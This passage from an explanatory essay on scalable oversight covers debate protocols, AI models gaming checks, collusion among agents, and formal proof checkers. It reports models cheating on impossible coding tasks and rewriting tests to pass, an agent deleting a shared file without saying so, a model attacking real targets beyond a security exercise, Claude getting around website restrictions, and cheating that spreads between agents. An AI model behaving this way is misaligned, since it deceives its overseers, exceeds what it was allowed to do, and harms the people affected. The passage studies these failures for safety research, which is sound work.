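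The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Elasky and colleagues compare a judge that hears a critic with one that hears only the proposer, while Carro and colleagues compare the same judge before and after it hears both sides. The evidence also differs. A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that case, but a judge who reads two short accounts of aviation policy in the 1970s can't check either. In both studies, some AI judges benefited and others did not.

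Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and adopted one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time. Discussion made the mixed panels more accurate but not the uniform ones.

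### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, but neither study tested that use. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answers. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the answer.

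Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer and raised the peak slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. The steadier accuracy matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, whether the answer was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect models trained through debate to exploit the judge unless the rules constrain them. They also note that the limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

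### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the earlier example about counting primes, one debater's total was wrong, and the opponent pointed to the half of the range that contained the mistake. That works only if the opponent knows which half is wrong. But Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that, in debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

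Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests prove that it is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a debater claims that it is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If the debaters keep splitting the range, they will almost certainly end at a small interval that contains no factor. The judge will check that interval, find the claim about it true, and wrongly side with the first debater.

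The judge can't reject every argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because a dishonest critic can claim that a long, correct argument might contain one too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, a judge who picks steps at random has to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, 29 checks give the judge about the same chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust.

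Making both debaters more capable doesn't necessarily help. A stronger critic can find more flaws, but a stronger opponent can build arguments whose flaws are harder to find. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by making debaters write out the whole argument, which gives up the main advantage of focusing on one disputed point.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimate was. People judge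 only the last and smallest claim.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so the estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If the prover does the same again, the next estimate is off by one point. A dishonest prover can't show that any estimate is badly wrong, so it earns very little.

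Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under these rules, training should lead the prover to answer nearly all questions correctly. The proof needs several assumptions:

- People judge the smallest claims correctly.
- An honest prover can correctly answer every smaller claim in its argument.
- The argument is stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed and fairly small number.
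- Each claim splits into only a few smaller ones. With q of them, the limit on the estimator's computation grows roughly as 2^(3q), so each extra claim multiplies it by eight.
- Training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.

An honest prover can win only with a stable argument that it fully understands. An estimator can defeat a dishonest prover even if neither condition holds, using computing power not much greater than the prover's. The protocol rejects arguments that are true but unstable. The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which a version dated July 2026 corrects.

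An example about scientific papers shows what stability means. Suppose a conclusion is true if most papers in a field support it, and the prover says that two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers the prover counted as support don't support it, so checking one of those papers at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake. Here ρ is 4. But if the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single mistake among those 50 can overturn it, and ρ is 50. In a proof where every step is necessary, ρ equals the number of steps.

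*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a simpler protocol. The second debater either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a smaller claim at random, weighted by how much each one matters. If ρ is 4 and the debate goes five levels deep, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4^5) chance of catching a false claim, and about 3,000 debates would catch it 95% of the time. If each claim depends on 99 papers or smaller claims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion checks.

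This protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee that honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does, instead of only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, so the weakness with delicate arguments is not specific to these two designs.

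In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The answer depends on whether real questions have stable arguments, which the theorem can't settle. The guarantees also cover only the verdict, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can reach the right verdict with accurate statements and still influence the judge through what else they choose to convey.

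### What the judge needs

The gap in general ability between a model and its judge is a poor guide to whether debate will work. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 points more of the programming problems than its judge, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its own. Debate added 14.0 points in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The difference was that Qwen3.5-122B recognised wrong solutions better than its judge did, while gpt-oss-120B was no better at this than its judge.

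The gap between judge and debaters can also be too small or too large for debate to help. Carro and colleagues note that in the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. A judge that knows as much as the critic has little to learn from it, and one that knows far less may not be able to follow the argument. But the gap alone can't explain the results of Carro and colleagues' own experiment, because people gained the most from debate even though they were probably the judges furthest behind the debaters.

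The judge's absolute ability matters because the judge has to check the arguments it is given. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key. It learned to recognise wrong answers well but was much slower to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict, so the critic's knowledge was not the main obstacle. A better protocol can partly make up for a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length, adding a rebuttal brought the trained model's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge.

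Access to evidence seems to matter most, provided the judge can check it. Debate worked well when debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, and when a critic could point to a specific error in a program or puzzle. It did little for AI judges that already knew the facts or had no way to test a disputed claim. In theory, prover-estimator debate likewise requires small claims that people can judge correctly. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models work together to reduce a disagreement to points that a weak judge can verify. The paper reports that this improved judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9%.

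An upgrade can change any of these conditions. A new debater may be a better critic, or it may make arguments that the old judge can't check. Developers can test for this on problems with known answers by measuring how well the critic and the judge each recognise mistakes, and whether the judge does its own checking. But they most need debate for questions without known answers, where they must assume that the same results hold.

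## Whether more capable models game checks or collude

Besides the accidental shared errors discussed earlier, there are three ways models can defeat a check. One model can satisfy the check without doing the task, which researchers call cheating or reward hacking. Several models can each neglect a safety duty because the others share it. Or two components can cooperate against the purpose of the structure, as when a reviewer knowingly approves bad work. Only the last is collusion. Researchers have a lot of evidence of the first, some of the second and very little of the third.

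Distinguishing cheating, neglect and collusion matters because they have different remedies. Cheating calls for a better check, neglect calls for making someone responsible, and collusion calls for changing what the components know about or gain from each other.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating by changing the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification. They told models to follow the specification and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models, cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software issues, but on only 2.9% in a similar set of short programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than its older Sonnet 3.7.

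The scaffold also affected how often models cheated. Letting them resubmit after a failure raised their average pass rate on the normal software tasks from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on a set of impossible ones from 33% to 38%. If a benchmark's tests are faulty, some of the gain from retries may therefore come from cheating.

Some models cheated far less on the same impossible tasks when they could stop and ask for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Every accepted answer to an impossible task is wrong, so the cheating rate is also the tests' false positive rate. Suppose GPT-5 solved 60% of a set of ordinary tasks, cheated on the rest as often as it did on the impossible ones, and the tests accepted every right answer. Then 74% of the accepted answers would be correct without the option to ask for a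 human, and 94% with it.

Some measured cheating may come from models misunderstanding the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was asked to show its "ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added that ability meant the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. Zhong and colleagues also found that cheating depended on the prompt's wording. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest.

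### Capability or training

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

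| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts more than passing a faulty test as cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up disk space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Each variant of a scenario ran five times, so the order of the top few models may depend on a handful of runs, but the gap between 8% and 50% is far too large to be explained that way.

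In these results, some of the strongest models cheat least, the reverse of the general pattern in *ImpossibleBench*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on security exercises in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect this behaviour. Its reported cheating rates are lower bounds, because the model it used to detect cheating may have missed some.

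Training is more likely than capability to explain most of the spread. The three sets of results disagree on whether more capable models have higher or lower rates, which would be unlikely if capability alone set the rate. The two GPT-6.2 models also have nearly the same rate, which fits a shared training method.

Greater capability could still lower the measured cheating rate without making a model more honest, because a model has less reason to cheat on tasks it can do. Suppose one model can do 60% of a set of tasks and cheats on a fifth of the rest, for a cheating rate of 8%. Another can do 98% and cheats on two fifths of the rest, for a rate of 0.8%. The second model cheats twice as often on tasks it can't do, which a harder set of tasks would reveal. Impossible tasks avoid the problem because no model can pass them honestly.

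Cheating is also hard to detect, since most studies rely on people or models to recognise it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead builds known shortcuts into its tasks so that a program can count how often models take them.

### Whether models notice the test

A low rate could also mean that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. In a study by Apollo Research and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, reported by The Decoder, models tried to tell tests from real tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on agentic tasks, where 1 is perfect. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but models could still recognise that they are in a test.

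The best-known recent case suggests that noticing a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. A model that thinks everything around it is simulated may behave worse because it believes nobody can get hurt.

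But that can't be the whole explanation. In AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic found much the same in other security incidents. After researchers edited a record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

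AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario and more often said they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising tests, or both. A developer can't tell which from the attack rate alone.

Incidents on real websites provide a little evidence on this question. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had run commands on a server it should not have controlled, submitted a sensitive form on a real site and reached data that required a token or a fee. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases significantly less severe than its earlier security incidents.

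The report doesn't show how common this is, since it describes selected cases and gives no total number of runs. Many of the cases arose during evaluations, so the model may still have acted on the assumption that it was in a test. The cases do show that a model may not treat a restriction it can get around as an instruction to stop.

Anthropic responded partly by changing the structure around its models. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It also built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The web restriction doesn't depend on the model's intentions, but the classifier has to recognise what the model is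 doing, so a new model could change how well the classifier works.

### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Cheating is a bigger problem for a structure when its agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments based on tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. Every agent was told not to cheat and could report that the task was impossible. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

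If three agents each work alone at the first rate, all three will cheat about 0.03% of the time. If they all see one accepted cheat and then decide separately, all three will cheat about 83% of the time. The agents had not agreed on anything, though an observer might think they had conspired. The rate didn't change when the cheating teammate also sent a message recommending the cheat.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, a reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too. When the record contained no verdict on the cheat, a warning from an honest agent cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

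Cheating also varied by model here. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid notes that another 2026 study tested different models and found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. So neither result supports a general ranking of the two companies.

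Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and getting warnings to the team before the work is accepted. Starting a new agent for each task may also help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%.

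### A duty that everyone shares

A team of agents can also become less safe when none of them cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the 28 real cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Treating only 27 patients, the minimum needed to meet the safety goal, would bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

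In the team, a project manager split the work into modules and eight coders wrote one each. All the agents used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, the gap was about 35 points, and with the two weaker models it was 5 points or less.

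The problem seemed to grow with capability on the first task, but not on the second, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of its model alone, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

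Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a duty to someone else. They had a model read the records and note whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often, and more often ignored or explained away the harm they did notice. Each coder kept to its own module, which is usually what a developer wants. The table shows average results across the five models.

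| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share of the difference explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | +15 points | 6% |
| Team with a lead and a document | +32 points | 62% |

The improvement from the group chat was not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, worked better, though its effect was uneven with two of the models. The most reliable arrangement added a safety document, in which the manager set out the requirements before dividing the work. The document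 hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious.

The explanation is less certain than the gap. The model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome, so it may have searched the bad runs more closely for neglect, although its instructions told it to quote evidence. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently accounted for the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic.

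These results support the earlier point about the drawback of narrow tasks, since a danger that belonged to no single module often went unnoticed. A safety lead reduces that risk by giving one agent the wide view and broad permissions that narrow tasks were meant to avoid. As a compromise, a developer could let the lead inspect everything and stop the work but leave the changes to other agents. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this.

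### Prices that rise without an instruction

The clearest examples of models coordinating come from economics. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market over hundreds of rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own profits, kept notes for itself and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they couldn't send each other messages. Prices still settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on small changes in the wording of the instructions.

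The agents didn't need an agreement to keep prices high. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 a round at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $80 for one round, but then the rival responds and both earn $20 a round. The seller that undercut gains $30 once and loses $30 in every round of the price war, so after two rounds of war it is worse off than if it had kept its price high. Each seller only has to see the other's prices and expect it to respond to a price cut. The agents' notes in Fish and colleagues' experiment often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war.

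Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested several models as a seller with no competitors, and only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. A model that can't price well when it has no competitors is unlikely to sustain high prices with a rival.

Later experiments found coordination in other markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) found that agents selling several products could divide the market by each concentrating on different products. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, though some models colluded more readily than others. This supports Drexler's point that free communication makes collusion easier. But Fish and colleagues' result shows that blocking messages may not be enough when agents meet repeatedly and can see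 what the others do.

### How far pricing is from defeating an overseer

Keeping prices high helps a pricing agent follow its instructions to make money for its firm, and it has no instructions to protect the customers who are harmed. A reviewer that knowingly approved bad work would violate its instructions, and would gain nothing unless it shared some other aim with the model it was reviewing. Pricing agents also meet the same rival hundreds of times and see the result of every round, while a developer can give each piece of work to a new reviewer that never learns what happened next.

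Vaid's experiment with a reviewer provides some direct evidence on collusion. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated. If copies of a model tended to protect each other, it should have let many of the cheats through, but it approved only one. However, the agents had no history together and no shared reward, so the test covers only the case where collusion is least likely.

Records of real incidents also contain little sign of collusion. Anthropic studied security incidents and found that each involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes cases of deception, but none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. These records can't include undetected incidents, and most of these agents may never have had a suitable partner to collude with.

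The closest cases to models cooperating against an overseer come from simulations. Anthropic describes case studies in which models acted against a user's instructions, and one possible motive was protecting another model. Researchers built these scenarios to find examples of failures that others could measure, so they show what a model might do but give little evidence of how often it would do it.

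None of these experiments combined the conditions that make pricing collusion work with a reviewer assigned to catch the other model. A good test would let the same solver and reviewer meet many times, reward both for finished work, and repeat the experiment with stronger models. Developers sometimes create part of that situation by accident. If they train a solver and a reviewer together and reward both whenever the reviewer accepts an answer, both gain when the reviewer approves bad work, much as two sellers both gain from high prices. Rewarding the reviewer for correct verdicts removes that incentive, but only on tasks where the developer can check the verdicts.

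## Checkers whose guarantee does not depend on the model

In mathematics and parts of programming, ordinary software, rather than a model, can check the work. A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. It applies the same rules whether the author is a student, a weak model or a deceptive one, so its guarantee should still hold after any upgrade to the model.

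### From statement to proof to check

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one with every step checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that people usually leave it to a computer. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first writes it as a precise statement:

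For all whole numbers a and b, if a = 2 × k for some whole number k, and b = 2 × m for some whole number m, then a + b = 2 × n for some whole number n.

The author then writes the proof, giving a reason for each line.

| Line | Author's reason | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 × k | Given | The statement contains this condition |
| b = 2 × m | Given | The statement contains this condition |
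| a + b = 2 × k + 2 × m | Substitution | Replacing a and b gives exactly this line |
| 2 × k + 2 × m = 2 × (k + m) | Distributive law | The line has the form of the law |
| a + b = 2 × n, with n = k + m | The two lines above | Together they give this line |

If the author had written 2 × (k × m) in the fourth line, that line would not have matched the form of the law, and the checker would have rejected the proof. Once the author had thought of k + m, the checker only had to confirm that it works.

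A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, even if a scaffold lets the model try thousands of times. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model tries again. The model's motives don't matter either, because a statement with a valid proof follows from the axioms even if a deceptive model wrote the proof.

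Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, includes a lot of software that helps people and models write proofs. A small part called the kernel does the final check. Faults elsewhere can waste time, but only a fault in the kernel, or in the software that runs it, can let an invalid proof through.

### What models have brought within reach

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. seL4, the core of an operating system, also took 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that it has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof.

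In 2026, Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The proof has 13 million lines. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages, has 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formalization exposed a problem in a published argument.

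Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same approach to everyday software in October. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is more than a person could read, but a sound checker can verify them without anyone reading them.

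Comparing the 123 libraries with the 20 person-years spent on seL4 overstates the progress, because the library proofs mostly show that programs don't crash. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*, the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input.

OpenAI's October mathematics papers mix checked and unchecked work. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after releasing them because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

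None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, so no checked proof failed. A sign error makes a step invalid, so a sound checker would have rejected a formal version of that step. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the checked papers are more reliable, since all three came from a single error and more than half of the papers had no code. The way the checker works is a better reason to trust a checked proof.

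Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result has been checked, either. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. The Xena Project added that, as of mid-November, nobody had systematically tested the code for the whole collection.

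### A program that cannot crash

The 123 libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Small test programs, called entry points, pass each input to a library. A proof can cover every possible input at once, which testing can't do. There are about 18 billion billion possible inputs of just eight bytes, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

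EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points and any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. No amount of testing could establish this. The proofs assume a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, one family of chips. A company that uses one of these libraries would need more than these proofs to make its product secure.

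| What the proofs cover | What a product may also need |
|---|---|
| The ways the test programs use the library | Other functions, or the same ones in another order |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| One thread of execution | Several threads running at once |
| The version compiled for RISC-V | A version compiled for another chip |
| A model of the chip and Linux | The real chip and operating system |
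| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Correct results |

The largest gap in the specification is that it doesn't require correct results. A compression library that silently returned the wrong file would satisfy it, and so would a program that ignored its input and stopped immediately. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", since such systems can still have bugs.

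More proofs can close some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole program compiled for x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V chips but much more widely used. Both projects verify compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

### Statements that miss their meaning

A formal statement can also differ from what its author meant. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would come to light because a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement.

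A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to translate a deliberately wrong step into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. The researchers behind the example found such silent changes in all the specialised models they tested, and the problem was worst in the models that were best at translating correct statements.

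These errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that produced statements Lean could read 89.5% of the time but faithful ones only 60.5% of the time, so about a third of the readable statements meant something else. In another study they cite, model judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written program specifications.

Letting one model write both the statement and the proof makes this worse. Suppose 80% of its statements are faithful. It proves 30% of those, because the problems are hard, and 90% of the unfaithful ones, because they are weaker claims. Out of 100 statements, the checker accepts 24 faithful and 18 unfaithful ones, so 43% of the accepted results don't prove the intended claim, even though every proof is valid. A better model that proved 90% of the faithful statements would lower that share to 20%, provided it wrote no more unfaithful statements than before. But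 if the original claim is false, any version the model proves must be unfaithful.

People can avoid this by settling the statement before the model starts on the proof, but some statements are very long. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main library. For the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take about 5,600 lines. According to the Xena Project, the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that the AI system proved the theorem. A proof is evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, but not against errors that make it too weak.

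The description of a proof can also be wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on an audit of 26 proof files behind the site's own pages. Six checkers accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

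Proofs about software need a faithful model of the program as well. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers asking Claude for a specification of Etcd, a data-storage system. Claude essentially reproduced one from the appendix of a research paper on the method Etcd uses. The specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across frontier models, specifications of this kind scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the real program.

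For many goals, nobody knows how to write the statement. A developer can precisely define what it means for a program never to write outside one folder, but not what it means for a news summary to be fair or for medical advice to serve the patient. Replacing such a goal with something measurable brings back the specification gap. A sound checker can therefore enforce some limits on what an agent does, but it can't certify that everything within those limits is harmless.

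### Faults in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel had a fault, and that an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, missed the error because of an unrelated fault of its own. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel's fault.

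A second checker adds protection, but less if it shares code or design with the proof assistant's kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that extra checkers help because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

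Lean now comes with four additional checkers, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that whatever it accepts is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's ability or motives. Users still have to trust that kernel, the set theory the proof assumes, and the software that compiles and runs con-leche. A version in another programming language reduces the risk from a faulty compiler.

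In November, mathematicians used the checker con-leche to help check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, an account of the checker's origins, Breitner (2026) says he has seen no AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring about current agents, but a safety argument based on it would depend on the models' behaviour, while one based on removing the faults would not.

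### Why stronger models need sound checkers more

A test suite establishes only that a program works on the inputs it tries. A program that fails on 0.07% of inputs, the average in Knight and Leveson's experiment, passes 200 random tests about 87% of the time. A model judge can be wrong even about the specific answer it evaluates. The strictest pair of verifiers in Nvidia's test accepted only 1.1% of incorrect proofs, but even that rate is too high for a long search. If a model submits 100 different wrong proofs and the pair's errors are independent from proof to proof, such a pair has about a 67% chance of accepting at least one, whereas a sound checker accepts no wrong proofs, however many the model submits.

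Larger searches and longer proofs therefore make soundness more valuable. Soundness also becomes more valuable for software, because AI agents write programs that their users don't fully understand, as Gavran (2026) points out in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*. Better models can also supply proofs that used to take years, which makes sound checkers more useful.

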